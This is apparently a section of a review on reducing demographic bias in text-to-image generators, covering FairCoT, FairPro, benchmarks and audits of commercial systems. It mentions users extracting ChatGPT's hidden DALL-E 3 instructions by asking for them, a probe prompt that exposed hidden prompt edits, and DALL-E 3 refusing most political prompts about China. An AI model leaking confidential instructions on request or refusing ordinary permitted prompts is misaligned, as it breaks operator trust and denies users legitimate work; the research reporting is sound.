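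Reasoning can also carry a stereotype forward. If the first step describes the typical engineer as a man, that description influences every later step. Al Sahili and colleagues, who developed FairCoT, cite a 2022 paper by Shaikh and colleagues, *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* It showed the risks of such reasoning on socially sensitive subjects when the model has no worked examples to follow. Language models have changed a lot since then, so that result is mainly of historical interest.

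More recently, *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues) measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and answers of five language models. The correlation between the two was below 0.6 in most cases. Even at 0.6, bias in the reasoning would account for only 36% of the variation in the answers' bias. Reasoning that reads as fair is therefore weak evidence that the answer will be fair, and an image generator adds another step at which the result can diverge from the reasoning.

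A rewriter can also introduce stereotypes by adding detail. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, had the language model Qwen2.5-7B expand short occupation prompts into long descriptions. "A credit analyst" became a woman in her late twenties, "a home health aide" a woman in her late forties, and "an agricultural scientist" a middle-aged man with a neatly trimmed beard. The original prompts specified none of these details, but a generator that follows the expanded description will draw the same kind of person every time.

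### How FairCoT works

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver described the first version of the method in *EquiPrompt* (2024) and published the extended version, FairCoT, in November 2025. In both, a development stage produces written reasoning about a few professions, and a second stage reuses that reasoning for new professions.

The development stage needs a system in which a language model controls the image generator, such as DALL-E inside ChatGPT. To generate pictures of nurses, the researchers told the system to think step by step, consider several races, ethnicities, religions and ages, treat people in these categories equally, and then make ten pictures. CLIP labelled each person's gender, race, age and religion. The researchers calculated the normalised entropy of the labels and used a second CLIP score to check that the pictures still matched the prompt.

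If the labels were too uneven, the researchers asked the system to "think again" and consider different religions, races, ages and genders. They repeated this until the pictures met a preset fairness standard, which took two to six rounds, with an average of 3.6 in the EquiPrompt experiments. The researchers used the measurements only to decide when to stop, and the repeated message didn't tell the system which groups were missing.

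The system then described the reasoning behind its final pictures, and the researchers stored the description. The description for nurses took four rounds and is mostly a list of five religious symbols or garments (a hijab, a Sikh turban, a cross, a Star of David and a bindi), eight racial or ethnic groups, three age bands, both genders and nine workplaces.

For a new profession, the researchers choose stored reasoning from a related field. For example, they reuse the reasoning about nurses for doctors, pharmacists and dentists. GPT-4 adapts the reasoning to the new profession and then writes 20 prompts, one for each picture. The first prompt for doctors describes a Middle Eastern woman in a hijab and white coat, consulting a digital tablet in a hospital corridor. The generator receives only the finished prompts, so the method also works with Stable Diffusion, which can't reason.

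Building the stored reasoning took about five hours of calls to commercial models. The fine-tuning method that Al Sahili and colleagues used for comparison took about 48 hours on a high-end graphics card.

### Results for 20 professions

The researchers developed the reasoning on seven professions and tested it on 20 others. The table gives the normalised entropy for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A value of 1 means an even split. Besides Fair Diffusion, the comparison includes DebiasVL, which adjusts the prompt's embedding.

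| Method | Gender | Race | Age | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| DebiasVL | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| FairCoT with GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| FairCoT with a small Llama model | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

For a single set of pictures, the rise in gender entropy from 0.47 to 0.97 would mean the gender split went from about 90:10 to 60:40. Fine-tuning did equally well on gender but worse on race. A race score of 0.74 could mean that one group made up 65% of the people and the other three about 12% each, while 0.96 could mean 40% and 20% each.

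FairCoT performed similarly with two other versions of Stable Diffusion. Gender entropy rose from 0.25 to 0.98 in SDXL-Turbo and from 0.50 to 0.98 in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and race entropy rose above 0.9 in both. These gains were far larger than those from fairness sentences in the same experiment. Age entropy improved much less in SDXL-Turbo and fell slightly in Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 0.40 to 0.38.

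The loss in image quality varied by generator. KID, which measures the distance from a collection of real photographs, stayed at 0.077 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but rose from 0.085 to 0.120 for SDXL-Turbo and from 0.104 to 0.122 for DALL-E. SDXL-Turbo's pictures also matched the original prompts less closely, with a CLIP score of 0.26 instead of 0.30. Al Sahili and colleagues suspect that SDXL-Turbo handles long prompts poorly. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, making 20 pictures took 97 seconds, compared with 80 for a neutral prompt.

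DALL-E's results are harder to interpret. Its gender entropy on the test professions was already 0.99 with neutral prompts, so FairCoT had almost no room to improve it. However, the researchers' own examples show DALL-E drawing doctors mostly as young men. A score of 0.99 is also suspiciously high, because a generator that drew men and women with equal probability would average only about 0.96 on batches of 20.

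The researchers therefore probably pooled the pictures from all professions before scoring them, which lets male doctors and female librarians cancel out. If so, the neutral prompts produced more skewed pictures than the table shows, and FairCoT may have helped DALL-E even though the score did not change. Pooling should improve FairCoT's scores less if the 20 prompts for each profession are balanced.

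### The same classifier guides and scores the method

CLIP's labels determine when the development stage ends, and CLIP also labels the pictures in the final test. If its errors make a skewed batch look balanced, the loop can stop too early and the final score can repeat the mistake. The test professions reduce this problem because the loop did not select their pictures, but all of CLIP's systematic labeling errors still affect the test.

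The difficulty is clearest for religion. FairCoT's prompts specify a hijab, a bindi or a cross, and CLIP then assigns a religion by comparing each picture with descriptions such as "a person wearing a hijab". The rise in religion entropy from 0.27 to 0.85 mainly shows that the generator drew the requested clothes and symbols. CLIP also assigned a religion to 61 of the 291 people on whom a human annotator saw no religious dress or symbol.

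Al Sahili and colleagues acknowledge that clothing doesn't establish a person's religion. Representing Muslim doctors by a hijab or Hindu doctors by a bindi may also give each religious group a fixed appearance, even though it makes the pictures more varied overall.

### The reasoning or the list of groups

FairCoT may succeed because its prompts specify gender, which is a simpler explanation than reasoning. Its 20 prompts for doctors specify ten women, nine men and one gender-nonconforming person. A generator that follows them will produce an almost even gender split, as it would if a short program had written them.

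The prompts also help explain why age improved so little. Only two of the 20 describe an elderly doctor, and most don't mention age. If the other 18 pictures all showed younger people, the age entropy would be 0.47, close to the scores across the 20 professions for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.49) and SDXL-Turbo (0.43). One list is a small sample, but as the mixture formula predicts, the pictures were balanced for the attribute that the prompts balanced and still skewed in age.

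Al Sahili and colleagues tested parts of the method separately. For the professions used in development, they compared the pictures DALL-E made after the first instruction with those it made after repeated requests to think again. The neutral scores come from their main results.

| Instructions to DALL-E | Gender | Race | Age | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
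| First instruction only | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| With requests to think again | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

The first instruction produced nearly all of the gain for gender and age, about 60% of it for race and half for religion. The repeated requests helped mainly with race and religion, which have more groups to cover.

Some of that additional gain may be luck. The loop stops at the first batch that passes, and batches of about ten pictures vary a lot by chance, so repeated attempts would tend to improve the final score even if the words "think again" had no effect. This concern doesn't apply to the 20 new professions, because the researchers did not keep generating batches for them until one passed.

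The comparison also can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of listing groups, because the first instruction asks for both. The published tests don't include a better control, which would give the language model the same list of groups and ask for 20 prompts without reasoning.

The closest evidence comes from a test that compared ways of choosing which stored reasoning to reuse. Reasoning from a related profession gave entropies of 0.97 for both gender and race. Reasoning chosen at random gave 0.99 for gender and 0.92 for race, so a text about an unrelated job worked almost as well. These texts mainly share their list of groups, since duties and workplaces differ between professions.

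Writing a separate prompt for each picture also increased gender and race diversity. When DALL-E worked directly from the reasoning, ten pictures at a time, gender entropy was 0.92 and race entropy was 0.82. With separate prompts, they were 0.99 and 0.94. Age entropy fell from 0.90 to 0.58, perhaps because the separate prompts seldom mentioned age.

Some of the prompts read as if the language model had filled in a form. Six of the 20 prompts that the small Llama model wrote for "a kid with a dog" describe a "middle-aged" child. Two of the 20 leave out the dog and have the child play with a cat and another animal. GPT-4 adapted its list for doctors from the reasoning for nurses, and the list includes a male nurse who later became a doctor.

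Listing alternatives is still useful, for objects as well as people. When Al Sahili and colleagues asked DALL-E for a person with a computer, 90% of the 20 images from the neutral prompt showed an Apple machine. With FairCoT, 15% did, and six other brands appeared.

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) also refines prompts repeatedly, but it guides the changes with a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, instead of relying only on a language model's output. The paper proves that the process ends after a finite number of steps, while FairCoT's "think again" loop has no such proof. It reports substantial reductions in gender, race and age disparities, and it also audits eight generators.

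### How FairPro changes the system prompt

Older generators encode prompts with CLIP or a similar text encoder, but many newer ones use a full language model. Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, and SANA1.5, a smaller open generator, uses Gemma 2. The language model reads the user's prompt together with a system prompt and passes an embedding to the part that draws the picture. Park and colleagues write this as

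e = f(u; s), x = g(e, ε)

where u is the user's prompt, s is the system prompt, e is the embedding, ε is random noise and x is the picture. FairCoT changes u. FairPro changes s and leaves u as the user wrote it.

Qwen-Image's default system prompt instructs the language model to describe colours, shapes, sizes, textures, quantities, text and spatial relationships, but doesn't mention people. FairPro gives the same language model the user's prompt and prompts it to identify what could go wrong, with particular attention to social stereotypes, a lack of diversity, and cultural or demographic assumptions. The model then writes a new system prompt to address those problems, and the generator encodes the original prompt under the new instructions. For "a female data engineer", the aim is to keep the person female and vary only what the user left open.

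This extra call takes about 1.6 seconds, which adds 5% to Qwen-Image's generation time per image and 23% to SANA1.5's. It requires no training, but it does require control of the system prompt, which users of commercial systems usually lack.

FairPro is only loosely a chain-of-thought method, because the model never writes down its analysis. Its instructions are to think through the likely problems but output only the finished system prompt. Park and colleagues also tested a two-call version, in which the model first lists the likely stereotypes and then receives this list when it writes the system prompt.

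### Whether language models inside generators add skew

To test FairPro, Park and colleagues built COMPBIAS, a benchmark of 1,024 prompts covering 256 occupations in four versions each. The first version gives only the occupation, such as "a botanist". The second adds one demographic attribute, as in "a young botanist", and the third also adds an activity, such as talking with friends. The fourth is a long description that Qwen2.5-7B wrote from the occupation alone.

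The researchers made ten pictures per prompt with each of eight generators, or 10,240 pictures per generator. Llama 3.2, a vision-language model, labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The researchers left out any attribute that the prompt specified. Their bias score uses Fairness Discrepancy to measure how far the groups are from equal shares, rescaled so that 1 means everyone belongs to one group.

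Four of the generators process prompts with a language model: SANA1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2. On average, they were more skewed than the other four (two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-Kontext) in every version of the prompts. Qwen-Image had the highest skew score. The language-model group also matched its prompts more closely, and both skew and prompt-matching increased as the prompts became more detailed.

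Qwen2.5-7B sometimes specified the person's gender or age in the long descriptions, so the skew in the resulting images may come from the descriptions rather than the image generator.

This comparison doesn't show that the language models caused the additional skew, because the eight generators also differ in size, training data and other ways. The ranking also depends partly on the judge and the age categories. When GPT-4o scored the pictures, FLUX.1-Kontext, which has no language model, scored 0.886 and SANA1.5 scored 0.859. With a different set of age categories, SANA1.5 scored slightly below both FLUX.1-dev and the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5. Qwen-Image remained the most skewed in both checks.

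Removing the system prompt from a single generator is a cleaner test, and it had little effect. Across the benchmark, Qwen-Image's score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 and SANA1.5's from 0.876 to 0.867, though SANA1.5's gender score rose from 0.906 to 0.916. Most of the skew therefore comes from another source, although the default system prompts may add a little.

Park and colleagues found clearer effects inside the language models. With the default system prompt, the embeddings of neutral occupations had stronger gender associations. When the researchers decoded the models' internal representations into text, they often found gendered words that the user had not written. The demographic attributes in this text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how often they would match by chance. The decoded text is also only a probe, since some of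 these generators never turn their embeddings into words.

### How much FairPro helps

The table gives the bias scores for the 256 neutral prompts, where lower is better.

| Intervention | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| User's prompt rewritten | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| Audit without seeing the user's prompt | 0.849 | 0.842 |
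| New system prompt without an audit | 0.823 | 0.816 |
| FairPro in two calls | 0.801 | 0.791 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed fairness instruction made both generators slightly more skewed. This is consistent with the experiments on fairness sentences, where general wording often shifted the mix in an unhelpful direction. Rewriting the user's prompt barely changed the score. FairPro reduced it by 0.055 for Qwen-Image and 0.111 for SANA1.5.

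Asking the model to think about likely stereotypes seems to have helped. Without that request, FairPro achieved about two-thirds of its improvement on Qwen-Image and just over a third on SANA1.5. It is less clear that explicit reasoning was responsible, because writing the stereotypes down in a separate call should then have helped at least as much. That two-call version did about as well as the single-call version on Qwen-Image and clearly worse on SANA1.5. Park and colleagues ran each setting once with fixed random seeds, so differences of about 0.02 may not be repeatable.

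FairPro also reduced bias with other judges and prompts. With GPT-4o as the judge, it lowered Qwen-Image's bias score from 0.897 to 0.853 and SANA1.5's from 0.859 to 0.806. The reductions were smaller on TIBET, an older benchmark, from 0.847 to 0.821 for Qwen-Image and from 0.823 to 0.777 for SANA1.5. FairPro hardly affected general image generation. Qwen-Image's score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects and arrangements, fell only from 0.877 to 0.874.

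Much of the skew remained with FairPro, which lowered the two generators' scores only to 0.804 and 0.746 on a scale that ends at 1. But a score of zero isn't a realistic goal with ten pictures per prompt, because even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.3 by chance.

The gender categories raise the scores further. Park and colleagues use three and count equal shares of all three as fair, so a generator that draws only men and women scores 0.50 even when it draws them equally often. If the generators draw only men and women, Qwen-Image's improvement in gender score across the whole benchmark, from 0.925 to 0.816, would correspond to a change from about 95:5 to 87:13 for a single prompt. SANA1.5's improvement, from 0.906 to 0.771, would correspond to a change from about 94:6 to 84:16.

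Age barely changed, falling from 0.978 to 0.958 in Qwen-Image and from 0.946 to 0.933 in SANA1.5.

### Why the two papers seem to disagree

FairCoT rewrote the user's prompt and brought the gender split close to even, but the skew hardly changed when Park and colleagues rewrote prompts. The results most likely differ because the two methods put different things into the prompt.

FairCoT's prompts nearly always specify who should appear, and the person varies from prompt to prompt. Park and colleagues' rewriter turned "a doctor" into "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which varies the background but leaves the doctor's appearance to the generator. In the mixture formula, FairCoT replaces the generator's share for each group with its own, while Park and colleagues' rewriter only changes the wording that those shares depend on.

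A rewriter can easily miss this distinction if its instructions don't mention it. In one of the instructions for IMPLICIT-Bench, for example, Dai and colleagues ask for "a more balanced, less stereotypical image" and for a single rewritten prompt. They don't tell the rewriter to name a group, and a single prompt that named one would give every picture the same kind of person.

FairPro has a similar limit. It writes one system prompt for each user prompt. If all ten pictures use the same system prompt, as the single call suggests, their text input is identical and only the random noise differs. FairPro can make the generator's choice less predictable, but it cannot specify that five pictures show women and five show men.

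The measures make the gap look wider. The table shows how the same mix of men and women would score in each paper, assuming the third gender category in COMPBIAS stays empty.

| Men and women | Normalised entropy (FairCoT) | COMPBIAS score |
|---|---|---|
| 95:5 | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| 87:13 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 60:40 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 50:50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

FairCoT's gender score of 0.97 corresponds to a 60:40 split, which would score only 0.53 in COMPBIAS. COMPBIAS uses seven ethnic categories, while FairCoT uses four, one of which combines white, Middle Eastern and Latino people. COMPBIAS's average also includes age and appearance, which are hard to balance, and it probably scores each prompt separately.

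The generators differ too. FairCoT's largest gains came with versions of Stable Diffusion released in 2022 and 2023, while Park and colleagues tested FairPro on much newer models. But there is little reason to think newer generators would ignore named groups. In Park and colleagues' examples, "a male art teacher" produced men, and Peinl's rewriters worked with Stable Diffusion 3.5 when they specified visible traits. Giving FairCoT's 20 prompts to Qwen-Image and scoring the results with COMPBIAS's method would test this directly, but neither paper did.

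### Fair understanding and unfair pictures

Unified models use one system to interpret and generate images. If fairness in interpretation carried over to generation, the models that treated groups most equally when interpreting photographs should also generate images with the most balanced mix of people.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?*, compared understanding and generation in seven unified models. For understanding, they tested whether each model was equally accurate, and made similar predictions, for people of different genders, ages and skin tones. For generation, they gave the models neutral prompts for 52 occupations and measured how evenly the same groups appeared in the pictures. A classifier with 88% accuracy labelled the pictures.

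Harmon scored best on equal treatment in understanding but second-worst on balance in generated images. BLIP3-o ranked in the middle for understanding and last for generation. Janus-Pro ranked last for understanding but generated a more balanced mix of images than either. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between the two scores is only 0.14, although seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

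Specialised image generators did better than the unified models on the generation score, where higher is fairer. The best unified model, Bagel, scored 83, compared with 94 for FLUX.1-dev and 273 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that generators with language models were more skewed, but the models in both comparisons also differ in many other ways, which weakens the evidence.

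Zhao and colleagues then looked for where the skew entered two of the models. In BLIP3-o, the parts that interpret text and images showed little bias, but the layer that passes information to the image decoder amplified it. In Harmon, the skew grew rapidly during the first ten steps of image generation. A model can therefore interpret a prompt with little bias and still produce skewed pictures.

These tests didn't ask the models to reason about diversity before drawing. *UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning before drawing, but on tasks unrelated to demographics. Its prompts required the model to work something out first, such as how many objects remain after several changes. Eight unified models drew pictures in three ways: from the original prompt alone, after writing out their reasoning, and from only the final prompt their reasoning produced.

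Bagel's pictures were correct 6.6% of the time with the original prompt and 17.8% with the reasoning. Accuracy rose to 62.6% when Bagel was given only the final prompt that the reasoning produced. All eight models did best this way. Bagel's reasoning was correct in 93.4% of cases, so it was rarely the problem.

The additional length doesn't explain the result either, since repeating Bagel's final prompt eight times lowered its accuracy by only six points. Yang and colleagues found that, while generating an image, Bagel gave its intermediate reasoning more than half as much attention as the final prompt, so unwanted details in the reasoning could affect the image.

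This matters for debiasing because reasoning about bias has to mention the stereotype. A chain of thought for "a photo of a CEO" may well contain the words "older white man", and a generator that receives them may draw one, much as asking for no eyeglasses can produce eyeglasses. FairCoT avoids this problem by sending Stable Diffusion only the finished prompts.

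## What audits of commercial systems show

People who use a commercial image generator often don't know what has been added to their prompts, because the company can rewrite them on its own servers and show only the finished picture. OpenAI has done this since 2022. Outsiders have had to infer the changes from odd details in pictures, counts of who appears in them, and the rewritten prompts that some systems return to programmers.

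### The sign test

On July 18, 2022, OpenAI announced a change to DALL-E 2 that would make its pictures of people better reflect the world's population. The announcement, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, describes a "system level" technique for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". It doesn't mention adding words to prompts.

In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. If this compares two percentages, the starting one was at most about 8.3%, because 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%. The figure doesn't show who appeared in the pictures or how closely the mix matched the world's population.

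Users found the added words almost immediately. In *A Sign That Spells*, Offert and Phan (2022) recount that Andy Baio, a Twitter user, tried the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" on the day of the announcement. DALL-E 2 drew people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) describes similar tests by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. His prompt "a person holding a sign that says" produced an image of a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK".

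Zhang's prompt reveals added words only if they come at the end. If a program appends "black", the generator receives "a person holding a sign that says black" and writes the word on the sign. The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* reported that the revealing signs appeared only occasionally. That fits Baio's conclusion that OpenAI was changing only some prompts, though DALL-E 2's poor spelling could also explain it.

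An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed the inference, telling New Scientist that when a prompt described a generic person, the system added a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". In the mixture formula, OpenAI had replaced the generator's own shares with a preset q. Taken literally, the same weights would apply to firefighters in Norway and Nigeria.

Offert and Phan object that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". They are right that the model's associations stayed the same, but this doesn't show that changing users' prompts failed at the narrower aim of varying the people in the pictures. OpenAI declined to give New Scientist the access it wanted to test that. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found substantial bias in DALL-E despite OpenAI's claims, often in less obvious forms than in Stable Diffusion.

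### DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts

OpenAI was more open about prompt rewriting in DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT expands a vague request into a detailed prompt and sends that to the generator. In an early trial, OpenAI saw that the people in the pictures tended by default to look white, female and young, and changed ChatGPT's instructions to make it describe more varied people. The default depends on the subject, since Bonna and colleagues got almost only men in images of people with successful careers.

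OpenAI evaluated the change mainly by checking whether ChatGPT's rewritten prompts added gender and race where they should, and how often they named each group. It also tried passing the result through a second language model. The table gives the scores, which OpenAI says are meaningful only relative to one another.

| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
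|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched DALL-E 3 with the tuned instructions and no second rewrite, citing speed, performance and user experience. This configuration raised the score by 3.2 points, while the best combination would have raised it by 16.3. The released system is therefore little evidence of how well rewriting could have worked. The scores also don't measure how often the generator followed the new descriptions.

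According to the system card, rewriting can also change a prompt's meaning, introduce its own biases and go against what the user wanted. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human traits to things that weren't human. Describing one person as a member of a group could change how another person looked. In a scene with a female violinist and a male guitarist, describing the guitarist as Asian also made the violinist look Asian, while describing him as African had no such effect.

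Users soon obtained ChatGPT's instructions for DALL-E 3 by asking for them. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reports that different accounts received the same text, which suggests the model had not made it up. The instructions told ChatGPT to specify gender and race where bias is common, as with occupations. The Decoder's German article *Nach diesen Regeln generiert OpenAIs DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT eure KI-Bilder* quotes a rule that allowed the word "diverse" only for groups of more than three people.

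A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, quotes a stricter rule. Under it, rewritten prompts had to state each person's descent and gender directly, and people in one occupation should not all have the same gender or race. These rules avoid the vague word "diverse", which Peinl found in some rewritten prompts, but they still rely on a language model to choose people at random, which Gu and colleagues found such models do badly.

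### AlgorithmWatch's election pictures

In spring 2024, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated systems, generated 8,700 pictures of German candidates for the European Parliament. It used DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6 and SDXL, with four gender-neutral prompts in English and German, such as "X gives a speech to a crowd". Kayser-Bril describes the results in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*.

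The best evidence comes from the rewritten prompts, which OpenAI returned through its programming interface (API) but did not show in the regular interface. A German prompt meaning "Hannah Neumann gives a speech in front of a crowd" became an English prompt about "a blonde female politician". A seven-word prompt about Martin Häusling having dinner with his staff became a long description of a middle-aged white man with a Middle Eastern woman, a Hispanic man, a Black woman and a South Asian man. The rewriter added variety to his staff, whose gender and ethnicity the prompt had not specified.

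Kayser-Bril's other observations are less precise. In the pictures, he saw women who were mostly young, white and thin, and men who were often in their fifties, with beards and large chins. DALL-E's pictures seemed the most stereotypical. AlgorithmWatch did not count these traits because it considered automatic labels for age, gender and race unreliable.

The article's full headline adds that image generators make their biases worse by hiding them. The investigation didn't compare pictures made with and without prompt rewriting, so it can't show that rewriting makes the pictures more biased. The claim makes more sense as an argument about users, who may see a racially mixed group around a dinner table and conclude that the model has no racial skew, when a hidden instruction produced the mix.

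Kayser-Bril also infers that DALL-E looks up information online, because the rewriter described Alexandra Geese as an influential politician although the prompt mentioned only dinner. A language model could have learned who she was from its training data, so the rewritten prompt doesn't show that the system searched for her.

### Brookings and the "diversity filter"

Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, tested DALL-E 3 for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, soon after Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people. They read the rewritten prompts alongside the images, so they could see whether the prompt rewriting or the image generation had left something out.

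For "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt included "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", but slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed a mix of skin tones, and few people looked Asian. For "rich people" alone, the rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity, and the ten pictures showed little of it.

From this, Baum and Villasenor infer that certain words trigger "what amounts to a diversity filter". But there may be no separate filter. The instructions The Decoder published would produce much the same result, since "a group of" signals more than three people and "rich people" leaves the number open. Comparing one pair of phrases isn't enough to distinguish a fixed trigger from a language model that applies a rule unevenly.

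The test with "a successful person" is more informative. All 20 pictures showed a young white man, although none of the 20 rewritten prompts mentioned gender, ethnicity or age. The prompts described tailored suits, luxury watches and city offices. The rewriter had added a stereotyped setting, which the generator filled with a matching stereotyped person. Barve and colleagues later found the same pattern with GPT-4o as the rewriter.

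### Recent audits that count people

Newer systems still have strong defaults. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, by Roberto Balestri, examined Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (Nano Banana) and GPT Image 1.5 in early 2026. Each model made 400 pictures for each of four prompts, or 3,200 in all. DeepFace, a relatively weak classifier, labelled gender and race.

| Prompt, followed by "photorealistic" | Men, Gemini | Men, GPT Image |
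|---|---|---|
| a human being | 13.5% | 99.2% |
| a person | 1.0% | 63.7% |
| an individual | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| someone | 0.5% | 27.5% |
| All four prompts | 6.3% | 70.6% |

Replacing "a human being" with "someone" in the prompt cut GPT Image's share of men by more than 70 percentage points, a larger change than many fairness sentences produced. GPT Image's pooled share of men understates the skew. It is 0.21 away from an even split, but the average distance across the four prompts is 0.32, because "someone" leaned toward women and the other three prompts leaned toward men.

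DeepFace labelled 95.9% of the people in Gemini's pictures and 96.9% of those in GPT Image's as white. It labelled nobody in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black, and 38 people in GPT Image's. The exact shares may be off, because 71% of faces in Gemini's pictures of "a person" had a medium skin tone (type III or IV on the Fitzpatrick scale), which is somewhat inconsistent with almost everyone being white. Balestri suggests that makeup made women's skin measure darker. DeepFace may also have labelled some people white by mistake.

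Balestri speculates that Gemini draws so many women because Google overcorrected for an earlier male skew. The audit can't test this, since it includes neither an older version of Gemini nor any rewritten prompts. A general attempt to increase diversity also wouldn't easily explain why Gemini drew no Black people. An adjustment aimed only at gender, or different training images, would fit the results better.

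*Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) tested how a single adjective changes the gender mix of generated portraits. The researchers made 1,344 portraits with DALL-E 3 (through Microsoft Bing), SDXL and Midjourney 6.1, in two rounds about four weeks apart in March and April 2025. Of these, 576 came from prompts that did not specify gender. The table gives the share of women in the 64 pictures for each prompt and system.

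| "Color portrait photograph of a …" | DALL-E 3 | SDXL | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 48% | 88% | 84% |
| warm person | 45% | 81% | 88% |
| competent person | 28% | 0% | 42% |

Across the three systems, adding "competent" raised the share of men from 27% to 77%. The hypothesis that "competent" would produce more men and "warm" more women came from research on stereotypes, which associate competence with men and warmth with women. "Warm" had almost no effect, perhaps because two of the systems already drew mostly women and because some pictures showed literal warmth, such as a person wearing a woolly hat.

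Weinmann and colleagues suggest that companies' attempts to reduce bias may explain the unexpected surplus of women. DALL-E 3, whose prompt rewriting OpenAI has documented, had no such surplus. A rewriter that names men and women equally often would produce DALL-E 3's near-even split for "person", but it should also have kept the split even for "competent person". Weinmann and colleagues also point out that the words "color portrait" may favour women, which would explain the surplus without any intervention.

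Another 768 pictures, generated from prompts for "a man" or "a woman", show that depicting equal numbers of men and women doesn't guarantee equal treatment. On average, men's faces filled more of the frame, while women tilted their heads further and, in the two systems that drew smiling people, smiled more broadly. The gender differences in face size and head tilt were largest in DALL-E 3, the system with the most even split between men and women.

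### WORLDVIEW tests the rewriter separately

Counting people in finished images can't show whether a skew came from the prompt rewriter or the image generator. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) address this problem with a benchmark called WORLDVIEW. It covers stereotypes about places and cultures, not gender or racial shares, but its method would work for those.

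The benchmark starts with 280 everyday scenes in English, such as "a living room", spread evenly over 14 subjects including family, work, politics and policing. The researchers translated each scene and added a place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. The English originals and 31 pairings of language and place, in 15 languages, give 280 × 32 = 8,960 prompts. Native speakers checked the translations.

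Urman and colleagues sent every prompt to three systems that return their rewritten prompts: DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026. For GPT Image 1.5, they chose GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model, as the rewriter. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about mainland China but under 17% of those about English-speaking countries, so its results lack many political scenes for some places.

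Their first measure shows how far naming a place moves the rewritten prompt from the version with no place:

markedness = 1 − cos(e₀, e_c)

Here e₀ and e_c are embeddings of the two rewritten prompts, and a higher score means they differ more. Some difference is desirable, since a street in Cairo should not look like one in Chicago. The researchers wanted to know which places the systems treated as closest to normal. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African places also scored high.

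The second measure looks for a small set of clichés that turns up whatever the subject. It is the average of two fractions:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place. Spread is the share of prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. For Switzerland and the Nordic places, prevalence was only 15–22%, but spread was 77–96%. Words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in nearly every prompt, including those about politics or advertising.

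Urman and colleagues say that flattening requires both fractions to be high, but a simple average doesn't ensure this. A prevalence of 0.20 and a spread of 0.90 average 0.55, the same as two scores of 0.55. The ranking therefore mostly identifies places whose clichés appear everywhere, which is still useful.

Some rewritten prompts added national stereotypes. GPT Image's rewriter put a Finnish lawyer in front of snow-dusted buildings. DALL-E 3's rewriter added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to a prompt about an Australian opposition politician, and placed pyramids behind a person exercising in Egypt. For Mexico, the most distinctive words across the systems included "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus". The researchers judged which terms were stereotypes by reading the word lists, without asking people from each place.

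### How the causal test works

Stereotypes in a rewritten prompt may not change the image if the generator would have drawn them anyway. Outsiders can't check this in a commercial system because the generator never receives the original prompt. Urman and colleagues therefore gave GPT Image's original and rewritten prompts to two open generators that have no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev.

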